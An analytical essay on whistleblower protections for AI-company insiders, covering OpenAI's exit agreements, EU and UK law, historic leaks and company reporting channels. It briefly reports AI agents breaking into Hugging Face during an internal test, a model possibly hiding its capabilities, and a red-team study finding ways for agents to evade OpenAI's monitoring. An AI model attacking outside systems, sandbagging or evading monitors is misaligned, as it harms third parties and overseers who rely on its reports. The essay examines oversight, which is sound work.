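Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on social media that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called the provision an embarrassment and said he hadn't known about it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post.

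Vox then published company documents that former employees had supplied. They included a termination letter, signed by senior executive Jason Kwon, that required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement, and Altman had signed other documents related to the clawback. His signature made his account harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he had read every clause.

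OpenAI backed down and wrote to former employees that it had not canceled their vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also told them it would not enforce the ban on criticism, and it promised to remove the ban from its standard exit paperwork. OpenAI had therefore conceded much of the first commitment by the time the open letter appeared, although no law stopped it from breaking these promises.

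This case is a good example for defenders of going public, because a secret policy that had silenced people for years ended soon after a reporter described it. But former employees presumably broke their agreements by giving Vox the documents, so the case supports leaking at least as much as a legal right to speak.

The insiders' 2024 complaint to the SEC about the agreements does not appear to have led to any public enforcement action. Its clearest result was in Congress, where Senator Grassley obtained a letter the whistleblowers had sent to the SEC's chairman, wrote to Altman about it, and introduced the AWPA the next year.

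Even if the SEC had acted, the fine might not have been large. By November 2024, it had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede reporting, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) from the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The largest penalty was $18 million, about what nine people in Kokotajlo's position stood to lose combined.

OpenAI's retreat also left a subtler kind of pressure in place. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees at many AI companies depend on tender offers, which are share sales the company controls. A company could therefore punish a critic by excluding them from the next sale, without cancelling their shares. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation. That wording might not cover exclusion from a tender offer, so the law would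 be better if it named both.

### Why an unenforceable agreement still silences people

A court might well have refused to enforce OpenAI's agreement against someone who reported a crime to the government. But most of the specialists GAO interviewed said that broad or unclear NDAs discourage people from reporting wrongdoing even when no court would enforce them, because the people who sign them don't know they are unenforceable.

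An employee can pay a lawyer to find out whether the agreement is enforceable, but some of the specialists said that legal fees and the fear of a long court battle also deter people. One mentioned blacklisting, which can end a career in the field. Suppose an engineer with $2 million in vested shares thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that her agreement would hold up. A clause that cost the company almost nothing then gives her an expected loss of $200,000, plus legal fees, if she speaks out, and she gains nothing personally from giving the warning.

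Sayidali and colleagues write that GAO "found" this chilling effect, which is a little too strong. GAO's evidence comes from interviews with officials and with six organizations, which it chose for their experience with disclosures and partly through referrals. It didn't measure how many employees had kept quiet because of an NDA, which would be hard to do because those employees haven't come forward. But the chilling effect is plausible, and it would help explain why companies keep writing clauses they could not enforce.

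Federal agencies have tried to counter the effect. The Federal Trade Commission and the Labor Department have stated publicly that contracts cannot stop people from reporting violations to them. However, of the four agencies that GAO studied, only the SEC reported taking action against the contracts. All of these efforts concern reports to the government, so they don't help an American AI employee who wants to talk to a journalist.

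### The EU's three tiers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects some people who go to the press. It sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law. It covers breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security, as well as conduct that obeys the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true, and can report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to.

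Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work can qualify for protection, including contractors, former employees, shareholders and job applicants. The breach can be at another organization that the person deals with through work. A researcher at an evaluation group who discovers that an AI company has illegally hidden bad test results should therefore qualify, and the company may not cancel the group's contract in retaliation. The AWPA does not give outside evaluators this protection.

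The directive has three tiers. An internal report goes to the company, which must have a reporting channel if it has 50 or more workers. The company has seven days to acknowledge the report and up to three months after that to tell the person who made it what action it is taking. An external report goes to an authority the member state has chosen. The authority also has seven days to acknowledge the report, and must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. Governments are supposed to encourage people to report internally first, but people can go straight to the authority.

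The third tier is public disclosure. Article 15 protects it if any one of these conditions holds:

- The person has already reported to an authority, with or without telling the company first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be "an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest," such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
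- The person has reasonable grounds to believe that a report to an authority would lead to retaliation, or would have little chance of getting the breach fixed. This could be because someone may destroy the evidence, or because the authority is colluding with the company.

Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the directive for people who work in AI, write that someone may go public after an unsuccessful internal *or* external report. Article 15 is stricter. Someone who has told only the company, and heard nothing for three months, still has to report to an authority before going public, unless one of the other two conditions applies. Reporting to the company and then to an authority takes more than six months, or more than nine if the authority needs its extension. An AI company could easily release one or two new models in that time.

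A court cannot hold a person who meets the conditions liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This EU protection goes further than the Right to Warn signers asked for in their third commitment. The necessity requirement still limits what an employee can disclose. They could publish an audit showing that a company guards its model weights badly, but not the weights themselves.

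The directive also makes retaliation easier for an employee to prove than the AWPA does. Once an employee shows that they spoke out and then suffered some harm at work, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves that it had a good reason. No contract can waive these rights, and member states must penalize anyone who hinders a report, retaliates for one, or knowingly spreads false information.

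How much of this protection an employee can count on depends on the country. Koivula and Koch write that every member state had passed a law to carry out the directive by July 2025, but a 2024 European Commission report had found some of these laws inadequate, including in their protection against retaliation. Countries also differ in how they treat public disclosure, and many allow it only as a last resort.

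### Article 87 and the AI Office

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces, applies the directive to anyone who reports an infringement of the Act. It took effect on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A European employee who had reported the warning signs in June would have had to argue that they concerned some other area of EU law, such as network security.

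That date stayed the same despite a late change to the timetable. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The regulation did not change Article 87, and the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps August 2, 2026 as the general starting date.

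The delay still matters to whistleblowers, because a company cannot breach a duty that does not yet apply to it. Someone worried about a hiring system will mostly have to rely on other EU laws until the end of 2027. The duties on general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic make, have applied since August 2025, but models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

The directive therefore offers real protection to people who report problems with the newest models. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports inadequate cybersecurity for a general-purpose model with systemic risk, a legal category for the most powerful models. But they warn that it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This gap is serious because OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face,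 and an employee who had foreseen the attack might have had no infringement to report.

The protection also applies only to working relationships that fall under EU law. An engineer in Paris can qualify even with an American contract, but a colleague in San Francisco with a Californian contract apparently can't, even if both work on the same model and the company sells it in Europe.

People who do qualify can report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) reported. The tool is for people with a professional connection to a company that the office supervises. They can write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to answer questions and follow the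 case, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office aims to give a substantive response within three months, or six in exceptional cases. At first the tool offered little more than confidentiality, because protection against retaliation did not automatically apply until August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes.

The July regulation also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can inspect premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve documents. These powers are much closer to what supporters of official channels want than anything the US has, although most of an American company's records will be in the US.

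The directive protects a report to an EU body in the same way as a report to a national authority. But the deadlines in Article 15 are those for companies and national authorities, so it is uncertain whether three months of silence from the AI Office would protect an employee who then went public. Koivula and Koch expect reports through national authorities to get the strongest protection.

### Britain's protection for warnings about danger

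British law is better suited to dangers that break no rule. Under section 43B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996), a worker can disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show any of several problems, including crimes, breaches of legal duties, environmental damage, deliberate cover-ups and danger to "the health or safety of any individual." Parliament added sexual harassment to the list in April 2026, according to the UK government.

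The words "any individual" matter most for AI insiders because a danger to one person is enough, which is far below SB 53's threshold. The danger can also be in another country, so an employee at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London could report a risk to patients in California. Agency workers and many contractors count as workers. The main exclusion is for anyone who commits a crime by making the disclosure.

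Meeting section 43B is only half of the test, because the law also limits whom the worker can tell. Telling the employer is easiest. A worker can also go to a regulator on an official list if they reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. To go to a journalist, they usually have to satisfy section 43G. They must believe the information to be substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be in one of three situations:

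- They reasonably believe that the employer will punish them if they report to it or to a listed regulator.
- The list has no regulator for the problem, and they reasonably believe that the employer would probably hide or destroy evidence if they told it.
- They have already told the employer or a listed regulator substantially the same thing.

The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. The factors include who received the information, how serious the problem is, whether it is continuing, and what the employer did after an earlier warning. A court must also consider whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality the employer owed to someone else, such as a hospital that had shared data for a test.

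Section 43H does not require any of the three situations if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature." The worker can then go public without telling anyone else first, though they still have to believe the information, must not be seeking personal gain, and must act reasonably. Whether they acted reasonably depends heavily on whom they told. Telling a specialist reporter who will check the facts with the company is much easier to defend than posting on a public forum where anyone can read how the attack works.

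The researcher who expected an attack on hospitals to kill 30 people would be far better protected in London than in San Francisco. She could talk to a newspaper under section 43G if a court thought the disclosure reasonable, because she reasonably believes that lives are in danger and has already told her manager. Section 43H would probably cover her too. In Paris, she would first have to identify a breach of EU law. She would then have to report to an authority and wait, unless she could show that the danger was imminent or manifest, or that an authority was unlikely to help.

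In London, her NDA would not stop her, because section 43J voids any clause to the extent that it forbids a protected disclosure. But the section sets no penalty for writing such a clause, so a British employer can still use one to frighten its staff. She also could not be sure in advance that a court would find her conduct reasonable. The EU's conditions are narrower, but someone relying on a missed deadline can confirm that it has passed before going public.

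### Would people stop using official channels?

Supporters of official channels worry that a right to go public would weaken them. An employee who can call a reporter has less reason to write to a regulator, and news coverage may alert the company before investigators have secured the evidence. A mistaken accusation also does more damage in a newspaper than in a confidential file. The Council of the European Union (2019), where the member states' governments negotiate, made a related argument while working on the directive. It wanted governments to encourage internal reports first, because these help fix problems early and prevent unjustified damage to a company's reputation.

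Defenders of this right reply that it depends on the channels failing. Someone in the EU who goes to the press without a good reason to skip the authorities loses the directive's protection, so they have a strong incentive to try the authorities first. The deadline also puts pressure on the authority, since the whistleblower may be free to go public if it doesn't respond in time. The directive's final text lets people choose between internal and external reporting, a flexibility that eucrim credits to the European Parliament. Someone who distrusts the company can therefore go straight to an authority instead of a newspaper.

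This reply is convincing about ordinary cases, in which an employee reports a problem and waits, but less so about emergencies. Many people in AI safety sincerely believe that the next generation of models could cause a catastrophe, and to them almost any shortcut in testing may look like an imminent danger. The requirement of reasonable grounds should screen out the weakest claims, but judges would have to assess technical forecasts that experts disagree about. An employee who wrongly predicted the judge's ruling would lose their protection after the information was already public.

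The condition that nobody took "appropriate action" has the same weakness as the AWPA's "respond" wording, because a company could add a flimsy filter shortly before the deadline. The problem is smaller in the EU, where employees don't need to prove anything about the response when they report to the company or an authority. It arises only if they go public on the ground that those reports failed.

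A conditional right also works best where there is an official channel worth trying. Under the version that Gitau and colleagues propose for the AWPA, an American employee could plausibly argue from the first day that no official was equipped to deal with the problem, because there is no office for AI warnings. If Congress wants people to go to the government before the press, it will have to provide a channel that can handle their warnings.

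## The case for leaking without permission

European and British law protects insiders who go to the press only if they meet conditions that a legislature sets and a judge later applies. A more radical camp thinks insiders may sometimes leak without meeting any such conditions, and even break the law, when the institutions that should receive their reports are part of the problem. They argue mainly from three leaks of American national security documents.

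### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, which ran to 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who had helped write the study, later read all of it at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Pentagon. He began photocopying it in October 1969. *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019) recounts that newspaper articles on the study showed how each administration since Harry Truman's had misled the public about the war.

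Ellsberg spent more than a year trying to get Congress to release the study. He gave it to Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. In the memoir chapter *Daniel Ellsberg's Efforts to Release the Pentagon Papers to Congress*, he recalls that Fulbright asked the Defense Department for an official copy several times without success. Fulbright's aide feared that the executive branch would stop sharing secrets with the Senate if the committee published the study. Senator George McGovern agreed to read it aloud in the Senate, where the Constitution would protect him, but changed his mind a week later. Senator Charles Mathias preferred newer documents about President Nixon's own policy.

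In March 1971, Ellsberg turned to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at The New York Times. In *Daniel Ellsberg's Relations with Neil Sheehan*, Ellsberg explains that he let Sheehan read the study and take notes, but not copy it until the Times was ready to publish large parts of it. According to The Intercept (2023), Sheehan lied to him, and on March 23 told his bureau chief that he had the whole study. So Ellsberg had less control over the leak than he thought, even though he had chosen the reporter.

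The Times began publishing on June 13. After a court halted its series, Ellsberg gave copies to The Washington Post and, by his count in *A Pentagon Papers documentary*, to nineteen newspapers in all. He held back four volumes about secret peace contacts between 1964 and 1968 because he accepted that they were especially sensitive, according to University of Texas Press, which later published them.

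The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on June 30 that the government had not justified blocking publication. The ruling protected the newspapers but not Ellsberg, who faced twelve felony charges and up to 115 years in prison. In May 1973, a judge dismissed the case because of government misconduct, including a White House unit's burglary of the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. No court decided whether Ellsberg had been entitled to leak the study.

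### Manning and Snowden

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 750,000 documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. They included military logs from Iraq and Afghanistan, about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and a video of an American helicopter attack on unarmed civilians in Baghdad.

The philosopher Candice Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, describes what Manning tried before leaking. Manning had learned that Iraqi police were holding 15 people for printing "anti-Iraqi" literature, which turned out to describe corruption in the Iraqi government. When she reported this, a superior told her to drop it. She also tried to contact The New York Times, without success. Delmas treats this as a good-faith attempt, but Manning's complaint was about 15 prisoners, and its failure does little to justify releasing a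 quarter of a million cables about other things.

A court-martial acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy, convicted her on 20 other counts and sentenced her to 35 years in prison. President Obama commuted most of the sentence in January 2017, and she left prison that May.

Edward Snowden worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. *Live and Let Leak* (Jack Shafer, 2014) estimates that he took hundreds of thousands of the agency's documents in 2013. He gave files to the journalists Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Barton Gellman. Among other things, the files showed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

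Delmas writes that Snowden did not try to go up the chain of command, but Snowden says he raised his concerns with colleagues and supervisors. The NSA says it found only one relevant email, in which he asked a legal question.

He did have reason to expect little from official channels. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had complained about surveillance to his superiors, two inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees. He later gave unclassified information to a newspaper, and the Justice Department charged him under the Espionage Act, a 1917 law against spying. It dropped those charges just before the trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

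Prosecutors charged Snowden with theft of government property and two offenses under the Espionage Act. He had already left the country and has never stood trial. Russia gave him asylum and later citizenship.

### The argument for breaking the rules

Put together from its defenders' writings, the argument has four steps:

1. An institution is doing serious wrong, or is following a policy that the public ought to be able to debate.
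2. Secrecy hides this, so nobody outside can object.
3. The people who are supposed to check the institution cannot or will not act.
4. The public is entitled to know, and only an insider can tell it.

Delmas makes the most careful case for leaking without permission. She accepts that leaking state secrets is normally wrong in a democracy, because voters have given elected officials the power to decide what stays secret. She calls such a leak "political vigilantism," meaning that the leaker crosses the boundary around state secrets to challenge how officials use their power. But she thinks a stronger duty can override the duty to respect that boundary.

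Delmas's version of the first step does not require a crime. Judges disagreed about whether the NSA's phone program was legal, but she thinks the public should have known about it either way. Snowden similarly argued that even an invasive program can have some legitimacy if people knowingly support it, but not if officials run it in secret.

The third step is the hardest to establish. Ellsberg, for example, found sympathetic senators who had the power to publish but did not. Cato Unbound's *The Role of Whistleblowers and the Importance of "Going Public"* (2019) argues that whistleblowers can fill gaps in congressional oversight because they have detailed knowledge that voters and members of Congress lack. Bellaby (2018), in *The ethics of whistleblowing*, argues that telling overseers a secret only creates another layer of people whom the public cannot observe.

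Delmas limits the argument in two ways. A leaker should generally try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think they would be useless, and should take serious care to reduce harm by choosing recipients well and editing the information. She thinks Snowden did this by working with professional journalists. She faults Manning and WikiLeaks for not sorting and editing the cables, which named people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. She concludes, however, that the benefits to public debate may still have justified that leak.

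The political theorist William Scheuerman prefers to compare Snowden to Martin Luther King. King drew on a tradition of civil disobedience in which people break a law openly and conscientiously to appeal to the public. In *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"*, Scheuerman (2015) argues that Snowden showed respect for the law by setting out a detailed case that the surveillance itself was illegal.

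Snowden, however, fled to Russia rather than go to jail as King did. Steven Aftergood, a longtime critic of government secrecy, considers this perhaps the most unsettling part of the affair. In a review of a book on leaks, *Secrets and Leaks* (2014), he calls it arguably a deeper breach of faith than breaking the non-disclosure agreement. Delmas replies that a life in exile can show sincerity, just as accepting punishment can. Scheuerman (2014), in *Civil disobedience for an age of total surveillance*, urged the Obama administration to show clemency, since there was no independent global legal system in which Snowden could defend his claims. Delmas has the better argument, at least while American law gives leakers no public-interest defense, because it makes more sense to demand that someone face trial when the court will consider their reasons for leaking.

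### Why leak a whole archive?

So far the argument supports leaking *something*. It doesn't explain why anyone should leak thousands of pages instead of the worst ten.

Fulbright asked Ellsberg for one revelation that would make a big splash. Ellsberg replied that no single page mattered very much compared with the pattern over many years. Again and again, officials privately despaired of winning, escalated anyway and deceived the public. He thought a reader might need a thousand pages to see this pattern.

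A large archive also lets other people check the leaker's selection. In a 2010 newspaper article, Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, defended what he called "scientific journalism", in which readers can open the original document behind a story and judge for themselves whether the reporter described it accurately.

Both points apply to AI. Suppose agents had done something alarming in 26 (2%) of the roughly 1,300 OpenAI transcripts that METR and Redwood Research studied. An insider who leaked only five of those 26 could make OpenAI look as bad as a company whose agents did it every day. Someone with the full set could count how often it happened.

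But counting requires only access to the archive. A newsroom or a testing group can examine a large set of documents and publish very little of it, which is roughly how the Snowden leak worked. According to Shafer, The Guardian's editor said the paper had published only 1% of the 58,000 files it had received, or about 580. The case for leaking in bulk is therefore good when the recipient is careful, but much weaker when the leaker posts everything online. Even Ellsberg, who wanted a large mass of documents in print, held back four volumes.

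Assange gave another reason for mass leaks in a 2006 essay. He thought they did the most damage to secretive and unjust organizations, whose leaders would become afraid to communicate with each other and so become less effective. This strategy for weakening an enemy could backfire at an AI company, where frightened managers might stop anyone from putting safety warnings in writing. It also gives a leaker no reason to separate a company's proper secrets from its improper ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leaks, National Security, and Freedom of the Press* (2012) complains that WikiLeaks attacked both kinds "with equal vigor."

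### Who gave the leaker the right to decide?

After McGovern backed out, Ellsberg's wife, Patricia, asked why he was so sure the senators were wrong and he was right. He said he couldn't be sure. But he had read the documents and they hadn't, so he had to rely on his own judgment.

The political scientist Rahul Sagar would find that answer insufficient. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that no single official can know with any certainty which disclosures will serve the public. An analyst who sees one program may not know what other operations depend on it. In his essay *Against Moral Absolutism* (2015), Sagar adds that leakers act for fellow citizens "who have not authorized" them to do so, and put those citizens' safety at risk as well as their own.

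The public also cannot easily undo a leaker's choice. Sagar imagines that voters, after a full debate, decide they want their government to spy on German officials. If a leak has already warned the Germans, that spying will be impossible, or at least much harder.

Sagar does accept some leaks, however. He is as pessimistic about oversight as Delmas, because Congress and the courts depend on the executive branch for information and expertise. He calls leaks "bitter medicine" that a democracy still needs, and thinks a leaker can be justified on five conditions. The leak must reveal an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, pose no disproportionate threat to public safety, and be as limited as possible. The leaker must also act publicly, though Sagar waives this condition when the wrongdoing is gross.

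People can apply these conditions to the same leak and reach opposite results. Shafer thinks Snowden clearly met only the requirement for solid evidence, and takes this as proof that the test is too strict. Aftergood thinks Snowden met most, if not all, of the conditions. Sagar himself thinks Snowden failed the test, mainly because all three branches of government had approved the programs.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the NSA was abusing its authority, which Sagar's 2015 essay defines as breaking the law. The month before the essay appeared, a federal appeals court held in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had not authorized the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. Snowden therefore has a good claim to have met even Sagar's test when he exposed that program. Sagar's complaint that he leaked far too much is stronger for the files on foreign surveillance methods, which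 the ruling did not address.

It also shows that the test is hard to apply before a leak. Two lower-court judges disagreed about the phone program after the leak, so Snowden could hardly have been certain of the answer beforehand. A leaker who waited for certainty would probably never act, because a court is unlikely to rule on a secret program.

Officials with the full picture can be wrong too. Erwin Griswold, the government's lawyer in the Pentagon Papers case, told the Supreme Court that publication would gravely harm national security. In 1989, he wrote that he had never seen any trace of such a threat. This weakens Sagar's argument about leakers' ignorance, but it does not answer his point about authority, because Ellsberg was not an elected representative, even if he was right about the documents.

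Delmas's best reply is that citizens always keep some right to judge whether a law deserves obedience, and that this applies to secrecy rules too. The philosopher Eric Boot, in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, thinks that even a justified leak cannot rest on an individual right, and that the law should instead excuse a leak when the circumstances justify it. His position seems sounder, since a general right to leak would protect careless and mistaken leakers as well as Ellsberg.

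### From governments to AI companies

Delmas, Scheuerman and Sagar were all writing about state secrets, and none of these works defends a leak from an AI company. The Right to Warn letter comes closer, because its fourth commitment would protect people who publish confidential information after other processes have failed. But its signers asked companies to promise not to retaliate. They did not defend mass leaks or argue that employees may break the law. Anyone arguing for leaking an AI company's archive therefore has to draw on the national security debate, and only some of that debate's premises apply to AI companies.

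Sagar's point about authority is much weaker when applied to AI companies. Nobody elected the executives of OpenAI or Anthropic, so an engineer who defies them is not overruling the voters. She may still be overruling a legislature to a lesser degree, because elected lawmakers chose to protect trade secrets and, in SB 53, decided what AI companies must publish.

The public also has a weaker entitlement to know what a private company does. Citizens can demand to see what their government does because it acts in their name and with their money, and a company does neither. Risk is a better basis for disclosure, since people whom a model could seriously hurt have a claim to know about the danger, much as the neighbors of a chemical plant do. That claim covers only evidence of the danger, such as a buried test result or an ignored warning, and not the company's salaries, product plans or model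 weights.

The premise that official channels have failed needs the most adjustment. The NSA's overseers belonged to the same government as the NSA and were bound by the same secrecy. An AI company does not control the attorneys general of fifteen states, so an insider whose managers ignore her can usually find an official who has no part in the problem. That official may be powerless, though, particularly when the dangerous conduct is legal. The case for leaking is therefore strongest where the law gives officials the least power to act, as it was for the San Francisco researcher who feared an attack on hospitals.

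An insider at an AI company can lack the full picture, just as an NSA analyst can. A tester may find a frightening flaw without knowing that another team has already fixed it. But an AI company can correct a false accusation more easily than the NSA, which often cannot respond without revealing more secrets. The company can usually publish the missing test results, as long as they don't explain how to carry out an attack.

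The two OpenAI employees' emails concerned a danger to outsiders, and executives had already ignored them. Under Delmas's conditions, showing the emails to a reporter would be fairly easy to defend if there was good reason to think that officials could not or would not act. Posting the July transcripts would be harder to defend because they contain passwords and attacks.

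## The case for confidentiality

Defenders of confidentiality would object to leaking the emails as well as the transcripts. Once somebody shows an internal email to a reporter, everyone at the company has to write as if reporters were reading. Defenders want insiders to take a concern to a manager, a hotline, the board or an outside evaluator that the company has vetted, and to leave the documents where they are.

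Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued for confidentiality in a June 2024 reply to the signers of the Right to Warn letter. *OpenAI #8*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces the reply. Achiam did not object to whistleblower protection in general, but he thought that confidential information from an AI lab could be "outright dangerous" in public, and that the letter would let safety staff release it whenever they saw fit. He also thought it would upset a valuable bargain, in which lab leaders had for years let employees talk openly about the risk of an AI catastrophe on the one condition that they kept the company's secrets.

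That deal is generous by the standards of most industries. Achiam overstated what the signers wanted, since the protection they asked for would apply only after other processes had failed. But the letter didn't say who would judge whether those processes had failed, and in practice it would often be the employee.

### What secrecy protects

Safety research depends on people writing down suspicions they can't yet prove. A tester who writes "this model may be hiding what it can do, though it could be a bug" is doing her job well, but the same sentence might read as a confession if a newspaper published it. If she expects a leak, she may only mention her suspicion in conversation, and the next team will have no record of it.

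Companies also tend to respond to leaks by giving fewer people access to internal information. This would hurt safety staff most, because they need to examine other teams' work. Mowshowitz, who is mostly sympathetic to the signers, raises a related worry that companies may stop hiring safety-minded people for fear that they will leak.

The security argument is strongest for model weights. A hostile state that stole them could run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards, and the developer could never get them back. Training methods are valuable too, because a rival that learns one can skip the expensive experiments that led to it. These risks don't justify hiding a missed alarm or a broken promise, because a company can usually describe either without helping anyone steal its weights or methods.

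Some safety concerns are hard to separate from trade secrets. On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and worries that the technique made the model harder to monitor. An insider can't easily explain such a worry without revealing something about the technique. A rival might then copy it, so a leak meant as a warning could spread the problem to a second company.

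Finally, one employee seldom has all the relevant information. If the OpenAI staff who let testing continue after the June alarm didn't know what another team had seen in May, a channel that brought both reports to the same person could have done more good than a leak of either.

### Internal channels in 2026

OpenAI (2026) issued a new version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* on January 12. The policy lets employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company report misconduct or an "AI safety concern", which means any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The concern doesn't have to involve a broken law or a minimum number of deaths. The researcher who feared an attack on hospitals could have used a channel like this, although California law would probably not have protected her.

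Reports go to the Compliance team, either directly or through the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline that OpenAI opened in April 2024. Compliance can reply to the person without learning who they are. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns, which Compliance discusses with experts and may pass to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

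In this review, Compliance checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, it is not a formal investigation. Suppose the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring had gone to Compliance next. The executives had the authority to decide and had received the warning, so Compliance could have concluded that this was a business decision and ended its review. The process works much better for dangers that leaders haven't noticed than for those they have decided to accept.

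The policy also allows people to report to any government body without telling OpenAI first, and it refers them to the California attorney general's hotline. An appendix for European staff describes when their local law may protect them if they go to the press. For everyone else, the list of misconduct includes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks."

AIWI had sent OpenAI comments on the previous version of its Raising Concerns Policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive at any leading AI company and counts 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations as at least partly met. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The new policy improves on this by having compliance coordinate reports,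 though AIWI could not tell how independent compliance is of the lawyers and executives.

AIWI also found no appeals process, no direct route to the board's safety committee and no wording that would clearly let an employee go to court to enforce the promise against retaliation. The text omitted some of SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates and a separate process for reports about senior leaders. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but an employee can't tell from the policy.

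Anthropic has published a narrower policy, which covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through an outside vendor's software. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern him. Evaluation groups that work with Anthropic also seem able to use the channel. The company has promised internal and external reviews of how the policy works, which AIWI considers a first among leading AI developers. Anthropic's website lists three channels for reporting safety concerns generally, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

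A channel for reporting breaches of the RSP covers only what the RSP currently requires, so an employee can't use it to report the company for breaking a promise it has already withdrawn. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at certain danger thresholds.

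AIWI reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026. They may still have internal channels, since SB 53 requires the largest developers to accept anonymous reports. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees. This is a weak reason, since OpenAI published its policy even though it also applies only to people who work for OpenAI.

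The last column of the table shows the scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave the companies' policies for quality in July 2025. The other columns are current as of January 2026.

| Company | Published policy? | Who receives a safety report | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance, which may pass it to a board committee | 3.56 |
| Anthropic | Only for breaches of the RSP | The Responsible Scaling Officer | 2.44 |
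| Meta | No | Not public | 2.44 |
| xAI | No | Not public | 2.32 |
| Google DeepMind | No | Not public | 1.54 |

ISO 37002, an international standard for whistleblowing systems, scored 8.35 on the same criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably score higher today, because both published their current policies after the institute's scoring. The scores also partly measure openness, so a company with a good private policy could still score low. The institute's overall grades from July 2026 are newer (C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a fail for xAI), but they cover 37 indicators, so they reveal little about whistleblowing.

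None of the six companies in AIWI's *AI Companies* publishes data on what happens to reports or to the people who make them, which would be more useful than any of these ratings. In AIWI's anonymous survey of insiders, one respondent expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. One quotation from an advocacy group's survey is weak evidence, but the companies could easily publish better. At least one company seems not to want the attention. The Information reported that an unnamed company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies.

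### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

Even with a well-run hotline, the company is still judging itself, so defenders of confidentiality also rely on outside evaluators, who can study sensitive files like the July transcripts without releasing them.

METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published on October 22, 2026, is good evidence for this approach. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI watched its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that when they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Employees' emails about poor monitoring that spring had brought no change. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models, according to its *How we detect frontier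 model misalignment* (2026).

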